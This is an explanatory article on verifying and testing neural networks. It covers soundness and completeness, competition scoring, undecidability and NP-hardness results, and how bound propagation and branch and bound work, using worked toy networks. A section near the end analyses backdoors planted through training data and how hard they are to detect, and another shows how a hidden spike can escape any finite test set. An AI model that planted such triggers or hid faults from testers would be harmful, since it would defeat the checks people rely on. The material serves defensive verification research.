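# Testing neural networks without formal guarantees: what unsound estimates of robustness and performance show, and why they scale

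## What it means to verify or to test a neural network

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Training sets the constants inside the function from data. Nobody writes down the rule the network follows, so we have to check after training whether it behaves properly. One way is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The other is testing, which means running the network on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs.

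Engineers have mostly tested neural networks rather than proving properties of them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional practice as evaluating the network on a large collection of points, and notes that the input space is effectively infinite. A network that passes every test may therefore still fail on an input that nobody tried. An *unsound estimate* is a verdict or figure that can make a network look safer than it is. Proof avoids this error, but the computation it requires rises steeply as networks grow, and for some kinds of network no general algorithm exists.

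### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network, the simplest kind of neural network, is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple function σ, the activation function, to each resulting number, computing σ(Ax + b). A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative, so it outputs 0, and on otherwise, so it passes its input through unchanged. If we know which units are on, we can write the whole network as a linear formula.

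Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) show that this simplicity does little to help a person understand what a network computes. One small network in the notes computes the larger of two numbers exactly, because max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. Another has the same structure but weights like 0.33 and 1.13, which make it unclear what the network computes.

A *specification* states precisely what the network's output must satisfy for every input in a given set. Liu and colleagues write it as the requirement that the output f(x) is in a set Y whenever the input x is in a set X. A *counterexample* is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Many useful requirements can be written in this form or a slight extension of it. Bollig's examples include fairness, where two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender must get the same decision,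 and equivalence, where a small network must pick the same class as the large one it is meant to replace.

We would most like to require that a network's answers be correct, which for an animal classifier means labeling dogs as dogs and cats as cats. But stating this mathematically would require a formula for which pictures show a dog, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who had that formula would probably not need the network.

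*Local robustness* is the property that a network assigns every input within distance ε of a given input x0 the same class as x0. The input set X is then a small ball around x0, and Y contains the outputs in which the score for that class is higher than every other score. A common choice of distance, ℓ∞, lets every pixel change at once, each by at most ε. A network can be locally robust around an image it misclassifies, in which case it gives nearby images the same wrong class. To rule that out, the specification has to use the true label instead of the class the network assigns to x0.

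### Three questions about failure

Once a specification defines what counts as a failure, one can still ask three separate questions about failures, which people often confuse.

Verifiers address the worst-case question of whether any allowed input fails. The answer depends only on the set X, and a single bad input in X makes it yes. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reduces this question to the sign of one number. If the specification consists of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", one can encode it in extra layers at the end of the network, so that the extended network has a single output that is positive when the specification is met. The specification holds throughout X if the minimum of that output over X is positive, and the minimum gives the margin of safety.

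The *failure probability* of a network is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution violates the specification. It is undefined without a distribution, and the same network can have a failure probability of one in a million on motorway footage and one in ten in fog. A tiny failure probability may be good enough if the inputs come from weather and sensor noise, but if an opponent picks them, the worst case matters instead, because an opponent who can find a bad input will use it every time.

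Performance is a network's average score, such as its accuracy on a test set, mean error or average reward. Measuring it requires a distribution of inputs and a way to grade each output. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a wrong answer is the only failure that counts, the average score equals 1 minus the failure probability. This equality no longer holds when outputs can receive partial credit or when the specification concerns something other than the label.

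If a proof shows that the specification holds on X, the failure probability is zero for every distribution on X. But a failure probability of zero under one distribution does not imply that the specification holds everywhere on X.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A method that addresses the worst-case question returns the verdict "holds", "violated" or "unknown". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a method *sound* if the specification holds whenever the method returns "holds", and *complete* if the method returns "holds" whenever the specification holds.

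Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "holds" is complete. Achieving both takes a lot of computation, so many practical verifiers are sound but sometimes return "unknown". That verdict means the method's approximations were too loose to decide, and the network may still be safe.

Liu and colleagues introduce completeness in the sense above, but later in the same survey they use a stricter definition, under which a complete solver never returns "unknown" and never wrongly returns "violated". A solver can wrongly return "violated" if it works with an enlarged version of the set of possible outputs, because part of that enlarged set may lie outside Y even when every output the network can produce lies inside.

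So a "violated" result without a counterexample deserves some suspicion. When there is a counterexample, nobody needs to trust the method that found it, even if the search was random, badly programmed or lucky. Anyone can check that the input lies in X, run the network on it, and see whether the output violates the property.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has run every year since 2020, builds its scoring on this asymmetry. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct verdict earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned 0, and an incorrect verdict cost 150. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof therefore falls on the one that claims a violation, and it wins the dispute only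 by producing a valid counterexample. At these prices, a tool that guesses "holds" after a failed search comes out ahead only if the guess escapes refutation more than 15 times out of 16. (The competition's files can confuse a newcomer, because they describe the counterexample and not the desired behaviour. "Unsatisfiable" there means that the specification holds.)

Replaying a counterexample is unreliable only when the output is very close to the threshold. Computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, so rounding can put such an output just below the threshold in one implementation and just above it in another. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so one tool could prove a specification, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and ran every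 counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise other tools that had returned "holds". Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

Replaying inputs cannot confirm a test's verdict that a property holds. The tester can supply only a list of inputs on which nothing went wrong, and rerunning them shows nothing about the untested inputs that the verdict also covers. In setting out the verification problem, Bunel and colleagues likewise stress that verification requires proving that no counterexample can exist, not just failing to find one.

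### Presence and absence

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point earlier about ordinary programs and circuits. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) begins with a machine at his university whose documentation promised a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform practically none of them in its working life, yet its users want every one to be right because they cannot know in advance which ones they will need. Testing only a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. As a corollary, Dijkstra wrote that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...", a conclusion people usually quote without the argument.

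Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. Digital images are also finite in number, so in principle a network could be tested on every one, but in practice there are far too many. If each pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image, which is tiny by modern standards, can stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, there are already 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374.

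Dijkstra's own solution was to argue from the internal structure of the mechanism rather than treat it as a black box. Sound verifiers of neural networks do the same by analyzing weights and activations, whereas a basic test uses only inputs and outputs.

### Conflicting usage

Papers in this area use "sound" and "complete" in ways that contradict each other. For example, Szász and colleagues class a heuristic search for counterexamples, such as an attack that follows the network's gradients, as complete but not sound, provided that the search runs the network as deployed. Completeness here means returning "holds" for every specification that holds. A search that returns "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample meets this definition, because a specification that holds has no counterexamples to find.

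The online guide *Soundness and Completeness in Neural Network Verification* classifies attacks and fuzzing (running a program on many random or mutated inputs) as neither sound nor complete. Under its definition, a complete method must always be able to determine the answer, but a search that fails to find a counterexample doesn't determine whether one exists.

Much of this disagreement stems from what the search returns when it finds no counterexample. If it returns "holds", it is complete and unsound in the sense of Szász and colleagues. If the same search code returned "unknown" instead, it would never claim that anything holds, so it would be trivially sound but not complete.

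Bunel and colleagues use a third scheme, in which "unsound" algorithms can only prove some false properties false, while "incomplete" ones can only prove some true properties true. Researchers who work on bug-finding sometimes swap the two words. If the claim is "there is a bug here", a sound tool reports only real bugs and a complete tool finds every bug. An attack with replayed counterexamples is then sound and incomplete, the reverse of how Szász and colleagues label it.

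The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. The online guide uses it for a network wrongly declared safe and then, apparently, for a reported bug that does not exist. A survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), uses a less ambiguous framing from statistics, in which the hypothesis is that an undesired event exists and the verifier's outcome is the decision about that hypothesis. An unsound method can miss an undesired event that exists, while an incomplete method can fail to confirm that a network has none.

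### A network small enough to settle by hand

Let f(x) = c − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 1 and c is a constant. The specification is that f(x) > 0 everywhere on this unit square. (Bunel and colleagues explain their methods on a similar toy network.) The two ReLU units have four activation patterns, and within each pattern f is linear, so we can find its minimum directly.

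| Units that are on | Part of the square | f(x) there | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | c | c |
| Only ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | c − (x1 + x2 − 1) | c − 1, at (1, 1) |
| Only ReLU(x1 − x2) | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | c − (x1 − x2) | c − 1, at (1, 0) |
| Both | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | c − (2·x1 − 1) | c − 1, all along the edge x1 = 1 |

The exact minimum is c − 1. With c = 1.2 it is 0.2, so going through the patterns has proved that the specification holds.

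Interval arithmetic takes less computation and tracks only the range of each quantity. Both x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and f is at least 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. That bound is correct but too low to prove the property, so the verdict is "unknown". The method does not account for the fact that the two units cannot both output 1 at the same point, because one would need x2 = 1 and the other x2 = 0. Splitting the square into six horizontal strips of equal height and running the same arithmetic on each improves the bound to about 0.03, which is enough for the verdict "holds" on the same network.

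If c is lowered to 0.9, the minimum is −0.1 and the specification fails. Anyone can check that the point (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, since 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1. The inputs that fail lie along the right-hand edge and make up 5.25% of the square. A random test therefore passes with probability 0.9475, and 20 independent random tests all miss the fault with probability 0.9475^20, or about 34%. A search that follows the slope downhill can also fail, because f is flat on the quarter of the square where both units are off.

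Other values of c pull the three questions further apart:

| c | Minimum of f | Share of the square that fails | Average of f | Chance that 20 random tests find no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.87 | 100% (there is none) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (a single edge) | 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.5% | 0.66 | 90% |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 5.25% | 0.57 | 34% |

At c = 1 the specification is false because f equals 0 along the edge x1 = 1, but the failure probability under uniform sampling is exactly zero, so random tests would not be expected to reveal the failure, however many were run. This is also a borderline case in which the result of a replay depends on rounding. The average output doesn't indicate the worst case either. A network that returned 0.57 for every input would have the same average as the one with c = 0.9 and would never fail.

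Checking four patterns by hand takes a few minutes. But each additional ReLU unit can double the number of patterns, so a very small network with 300 of these units may have up to 2^300, or about 10^90.

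## What cannot be decided, and what is too costly to decide

Two obstacles can stop someone from proving that a network meets its specification. The question may be *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. Or it may be decidable but take too long to answer. For example, checking every activation pattern of a very small network could mean checking 2^300 patterns. Which obstacle applies depends on the kind of network, the arithmetic it uses and the exact question.

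### Rice's theorem

The best-known barrier to checking software is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns what programs do rather than how their text is written. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose we had an infallible checker for programs that square their input. To find out whether program a stops on input i, we could write a program t that takes a number n, runs a on i, and then returns n². If a stops on i, t is a squaring program. If a runs forever, t never returns anything. Running the checker on t would therefore decide whether a stops on i. No algorithm can decide this for every program and input,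 so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem does not apply to feedforward ReLU networks. Its proof embeds an arbitrary computation, which might never end, inside a program. A feedforward network cannot contain such a computation because it always stops after a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons with zero.

One algorithm can verify every network of this kind if linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the bad outputs. It goes through the activation patterns one at a time, as in the two-unit example. For each pattern, it solves a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently, to check whether some allowed input has this pattern and produces a bad output. A solution to any of these linear programs contains a counterexample, and if none has a solution, the specification holds. Bollig uses automata that read real numbers digit by digit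 to cover a wider range of specifications, written in linear real arithmetic.

### Where undecidability returns

Undecidability returns once a network can run for an unlimited number of steps or read an input of unlimited length.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, one can build a ReLU network that, applied repeatedly, carries out the machine's computation. The network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. A recurrent network without outside input works this way, as does a model of a neural controller that repeatedly acts on a system and observes its new state.

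The machine's memory is a string of bits of unlimited length, which the network has to store in one or two numbers. The construction writes this string as a base 4 fraction, with the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit, so the bits 101 become 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a few ReLU units read the first bit. Binary fractions would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, and because reading the first bit would require a jump from 0 to 1 at one half, which no continuous function can make. Most numbers contain other base 4 digits and encode no memory, so the network uses its fourth number as a flag, which becomes positive and stays positive once the simulation reads an invalid digit.

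No algorithm can therefore decide whether such a network ever reaches a given set of outputs, even when it starts from a single known point. Running the network can show that it reaches the set, but if it hasn't done so after a billion steps, it may still do so later. But the proof depends on exact arithmetic. Each move along the memory multiplies a number by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4^k·ε after k moves, and a 64-bit number can hold only 32 base-4 digits.

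For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the difficulty comes from the length of the input. A transformer encoder reads a sequence of symbols, combines information from different positions through a mechanism called attention, and accepts or rejects the sequence. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of determining whether an encoder accepts any sequence at all. Many verification problems involve this question. For example, checking that an encoder accepts only sequences in which a value follows every key requires showing that it accepts no sequence that breaks this rule.

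Theorists study idealised encoders that give all their attention to the highest-scoring positions and read inputs of any length. No algorithm can decide whether any given encoder of this kind accepts at least one sequence, and this has been proved. The result still holds if the number of bits in the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. An encoder always finishes processing a single sequence, so a tester who tries all sequences in order of length will eventually find an accepted one if it exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no other method can detect this in every case.

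Encoders used in practice compute with a fixed number of bits, and Sälzer and colleagues show that this restores decidability. Limiting the length of the input does the same, since one could then try every sequence. But an encoder with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and inputs of 1,000 symbols has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. For encoders with a fixed number of bits and arbitrary ways of marking positions, Sälzer and colleagues prove that any method that is always correct needs at least exponential time in the worst case.

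### Smooth activations and Tarski's problem

Verification is decidable for ReLU networks because their graphs consist of flat pieces. Many networks use smooth curves instead, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can verify all of these networks.

The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Tarski's exponential function problem, open since the 1950s, is whether an algorithm still exists when the statements may also contain the exponential function. None exists if the sine function and the constants π and log 2 are added as well. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and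 a logarithmic variant of ReLU is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Finding out whether an algorithm can correctly verify all such networks would therefore settle Tarski's problem.

The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. If a network's largest output equals the threshold, computing it to a hundred decimal places does not show whether it reaches the threshold or falls just short. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and argues that relaxing all constraints by a small amount δ makes it decidable for any sigmoid network. Bournez and colleagues require a verifier to report a violation if some output comes within δ of the bad region, and to report none if every output stays more than 2δ away. Between these limits, either answer counts as correct. With that tolerance,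 verifying smooth networks is NP-complete, as is verifying ReLU networks exactly.

### Why reachability is NP-complete

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick algorithm for it would give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a quick algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP.

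A standard example is 3SAT. The input is a logical formula made of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

For neural networks, the corresponding question is whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given set. This is called *reachability*. If the set contains the bad outputs, a "yes" means the network can violate its specification. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues claimed that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) accept the claim but identify flaws in both halves of the proof.

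Katz and colleagues proved that reachability belongs to NP by using the failing input itself as the certificate. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not rule out that every failing input has too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLU units, which takes one bit per unit, and a linear program then checks whether any failing input produces that pattern. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an expanded version of their paper, derives from this that if any input fails, then some failing input can be written with a manageable number of digits.

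The other half has to show that a quick algorithm for reachability would solve 3SAT. One builds a network from the formula, with an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and must then force the inputs to be exactly 0 or 1 (or nearly so), since a variable cannot be half true. Katz and colleagues added a component that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a tiny ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. Unfortunately every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. Consider the formula (X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X), which no truth value satisfies. At x = 1/2 each clause has three literals worth 1/2, which add up to more than 1, so the network counts both clauses as true. The replacement that Sälzer and Lange propose, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues later repaired this half themselves in a different way.)

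Restricting the network rarely makes the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Bournez and colleagues show the same for networks with four units per layer. If such a network runs repeatedly, up to T times, the problem remains NP-complete as long as T is no larger than the length of the problem's description. If a short numeral can specify a very large T, the problem rises to NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution can take exponential time.

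A network is safe if the answer to the reachability question is "no". The question of whether a network is safe belongs to *co-NP*, the class of questions for which every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate, because a failing input proves that the network is unsafe. Bournez and colleagues note that this question is co-NP-complete. The obvious certificate that a network is safe is a list of all activation patterns with a proof for each, which may be exponentially long. If short certificates of safety always existed, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt. The verification competition can therefore require a counterexample from a tool that claims a violation, but cannot expect an equally short proof from every tool that returns "holds".

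In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) places several other specifications in the same class, including the equivalence of two ReLU networks, fairness in the sense described earlier, and monotonicity (the output never falls when a chosen input rises). Fixed precision does not make verification easier here either. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found verification in finite-width arithmetic to be PSPACE-complete for specifications about the bits of the numbers, and PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP.

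### A formula turned into a network

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, translates 3SAT formulas into ReLU networks in a way that one can follow by hand. Each variable X becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The literal X has the value x, and the literal "not X" has the value 1 − x. Each clause gets four ReLU units. Three of them, one per literal, compute ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), where ℓ is the literal's value, and the network adds 2/3 of each result to its output. The fourth computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and the network subtracts the result.

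When all inputs are 0 or 1, each true literal adds 1/3, and the subtraction removes any surplus:

| True literals in the clause | Added | Subtracted | Clause's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The network's output is the number of true clauses divided by three. The formula (A or B or B) and (not A or not A or not A) and (not B or not B or not B) requires A or B to be true and also requires both to be false, so no assignment satisfies it. The network for this formula has two inputs and 12 ReLU units.

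| Input for A | Input for B | True clauses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | not defined | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | not defined | −1/2 |

Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the corner of the square that they round to. The output is the sum over clauses of min(L, 1/3), minus a penalty for every occurrence of a variable in the formula. Each penalty is one third of that variable's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. Moving away from a corner can raise min(L, 1/3) only for clauses that are false at that corner. For such a clause, the gain is at most one third of the summed distances of its three literals, and the penalties for those three occurrences cancel it.

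For a formula with m clauses, the maximum output is therefore (m − unsat)/3, where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. In the example it is (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, so the specification "the output never exceeds 5/6" holds. If the last clause is instead (B or B or B), making A false and B true satisfies the whole formula. The output at (0, 1) is then 1, which makes that point a counterexample. Anyone who can verify these networks can therefore solve 3SAT. Soltanalian also built the networks for 18 random formulas and maximised their outputs with an exact solver, and the results matched (m − unsat)/3 to within 10^−14.

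### Approximate answers and noisy weights

Even approximating the maximum can be hard. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, for any fixed ε above zero, it is NP-hard to tell formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. It is therefore also NP-hard to tell clause networks whose maximum output is m/3 from those whose maximum is at most 7/8 + ε times that. If each clause contains three different variables, a random choice of 0s and 1s makes it false with probability 1/8, so the average output over random corners is exactly 7/8 of m/3. Unless P = NP, no quick method can guarantee a noticeably larger share of the maximum on all of these networks than random guessing reaches on average. Bournez and colleagues showed that, for networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, estimating the worst-case output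 to within any fixed error below 1/4 is also NP-hard.

Adding a little random noise to every weight is not enough to make every hard network easy to verify, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Soltanalian shows this for independent noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, added to every weight and bias. Under the same condition, no verifier that is always right can run in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. By contrast, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is very slow on some examples but works well in practice, roughly because small changes to those examples make them easy.

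Each formula in the proof either is satisfiable or has at least a tenth of its clauses false under every assignment. A threshold halfway between the two possible maxima is then at least m/60 from each. The total noise also grows in proportion to m, but with a smaller constant, so it changes the correct verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8). If only one clause had to be false, the margin would stay fixed while the noise grew, and the argument would fail for large networks. This theorem calls for more caution than the clause network, which a reader can check on paper. It comes from a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text.

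### Hidden triggers and uncertain weights

Some questions that matter for security are harder to decide than robustness. A *backdoor* is a fault that someone plants in a network, for instance through its training data. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a certain patch of pixels, the trigger, in which case it returns the class the attacker chose. Checking for such a backdoor means determining whether there is a single patch that works on all inputs.

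Wurm proves that if each pixel of the patch takes one of finitely many values, this problem is complete for Σ2P, the class of questions of the form "is there a p such that, for all x, …". This class is one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even if a robustness verifier answered every query instantly, a polynomial number of queries would not be enough to detect every trigger, unless the levels of the hierarchy collapse into one another, which most theorists think unlikely.

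Some detection tools let the pixels of the patch vary continuously so that they can search with gradients, but this changes the problem. In Wurm's translation of formulas into networks, an input of 1/2 makes both a variable and its negation false. The clause (u or not u or u) is true for either truth value of u but false at u = 1/2, so the continuous search reports a trigger in a network that has none. Wurm suggests that this may be why such tools reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

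An engineer may also want to know whether a network stays safe when its stored weights are slightly wrong because of radiation, a memory attack or imprecise analogue hardware. In ordinary verification the weights are known constants, so the constraints are linear in the unknown inputs. If the weights are unknown too, the constraints contain products of unknowns. Wurm proves that deciding whether some combination of errors leads to an unsafe output is then complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without activation functions, which are otherwise easy to verify, and even if each weight can be off by only a tiny amount, so more precise hardware does not remove the difficulty. The proof requires some pairs of connections to share a stored weight,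 as in convolutional networks, and the case without sharing is open.

### Does hardness favour testing?

Verification is NP-hard, but this does not show that large networks have to be tested instead, although people sometimes argue that it does. Testing may well be the right choice for a large network for other reasons.

If P ≠ NP, every quick method that never gives a wrong answer must give no answer on some networks, but those networks may encode logical puzzles and be unlike any that people would train. Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks, and Bournez and colleagues write that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on them. The time verifiers take on trained networks therefore has to be measured. A trained network may also have features that make it easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability takes polynomial time when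 the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, and units that are always on or always off throughout the allowed set X do not add activation patterns. A network with a million units of which only 20 can switch within X has at most 2^20 patterns, about a million.

The hardness results also apply to any testing method that is always right. A polynomial-time test that found a counterexample whenever one exists could be run on the clause networks to solve 3SAT. Gradient-based attacks run in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, there must be networks on which they miss failures.

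Testing is quick because it answers a weaker question, such as whether any of these particular inputs fails, or what share of inputs from a given distribution fails. But a verifier can also be quick if it may return "unknown", as interval arithmetic did on the two-unit network. If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a quick method that is both sound and complete, but they don't determine which of the two properties to give up. That choice depends on how often a verifier returns "unknown" on the given networks and how much harm a false "holds" would do.

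### What outputs alone cannot settle

A tester who sees only inputs and outputs faces a further limit, which unlimited computing time would not remove. Suppose a network f with two inputs really meets the specification f(x) > 0 on the unit square, and that it has passed any finite number of tests there. Pick a point p that is not among the tests, and a radius r smaller than the distance from p to the nearest test, with distance measured as |x1 − p1| + |x2 − p2|. Now define a second network:

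g(x) = f(x) − M·ReLU(1 − (|x1 − p1| + |x2 − p2|)/r)

The subtracted term is a spike that has height M at p, falls to zero at distance r and stays zero beyond that, including at all the tests. Because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), the spike needs only five extra ReLU units. If M is larger than f(p), the network g violates the specification at p, yet f and g give the same output on every test. Any rule that bases its verdict on these outputs must give both networks the same verdict, so if it returns "holds" for f, it wrongly returns "holds" for g. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, since the results are the same for both networks at every step.

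For example, the two-unit network with c = 1.2 has outputs between 0.2 and 1.2 on the square, so it passes every test on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points. Adding a spike with M = 2 and r = 0.0001 in the middle of one grid cell lowers the output at the peak to at most −0.8, but all million tests still pass. A million random tests would probably miss the spike too. It covers 2r² of the square, or two parts in a hundred million, so the probability that they all miss it is about 98%, and a narrower spike would bring that closer to 100%.

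To rule out such spikes, the tester needs information beyond the outputs, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. Given that limit, a fine enough grid of passed tests, each with some margin, proves the specification. But someone has to derive the limit from the weights, and for images the grid would need far too many points.

Ordinary training may never produce a spike like this. A tester who only wants the failure probability under uniform sampling can ignore it, because it changes that probability by at most 0.00000002.

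## How sound verifiers work, how far they scale, and what their proofs leave out

A sound verifier bounds the formula defined by a network's weights. That formula includes the units that produce any spike in the output between test points, so the verifier cannot miss one. Most current verifiers combine two techniques. *Bound propagation* quickly computes a range that is certain to contain the network's output. When that range is too wide to give a verdict, *branch and bound* divides the problem into smaller ones.

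### Bound propagation

The simplest kind of bound propagation is interval arithmetic. It starts with the allowed range of each input and works through the layers in order. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower end of each range with a positive weight and the upper end of each range with a negative weight. A ReLU then turns a range from l to u into the range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). This takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once. But interval arithmetic ignores the links between quantities, as we saw when we used it on the two-unit network, and Szász and colleagues note that this can make the range far too wide.

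*Linear bound propagation* keeps formulas instead of only ranges. It first finds a range from l to u for the input z of each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the method encloses its graph between two straight lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines for the ReLUs, from the output back to the inputs, produces a linear formula that never exceeds the network's output. The formula's lowest value on a box of inputs is easy to find because it is at a corner.

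In the two-unit network, let A be ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and B be ReLU(x1 − x2), so that f = 1.2 − A − B. Each unit's input z ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is (z + 1)/2. This gives A ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 and B ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and leaves f ≥ 0.7 − x1. This lower bound has a minimum of −0.3 on the unit square, compared with −0.8 from interval arithmetic and a true minimum of 0.2.

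Every choice of α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes to tighten the result without any risk to soundness. The tool α,β-CROWN, which has won the most recent verification competition, does this with gradient ascent on a graphics card. (In the two-unit example there is nothing to adjust, because both units enter with a minus sign and only their upper lines matter.)

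### Branch and bound

A lower bound of −0.3 does not show whether f stays positive. Branch and bound then picks an undecided unit and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each, so it no longer adds error. The verifier computes a new bound for each subproblem, drops those whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again.

| Subproblem | Lower bound on f | Lowest value on the square | Next step |
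|---|---|---|---|
| No split yet | 0.7 − x1 | −0.3 | Split on A |
| A off | 0.7 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.2 | Proved |
| A on | 1.7 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.3 | Split on B |
| A on, B off | 2.2 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 | Proved |
| A on, B on | 2.2 − 2·x1 | 0.2 | Proved |

The specification therefore holds. The proof has three final cases rather than four, one for each activation pattern, because the bound for "A off" covered two patterns at once. A verifier can finish on a large network only if its bounds cover enormous numbers of patterns at once.

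The same procedure can also find counterexamples. If the constant is 0.9 instead of 1.2, the initial bound is 0.4 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1. Running the network at any point with x1 = 1 gives −0.1, so the search ends before the first split.

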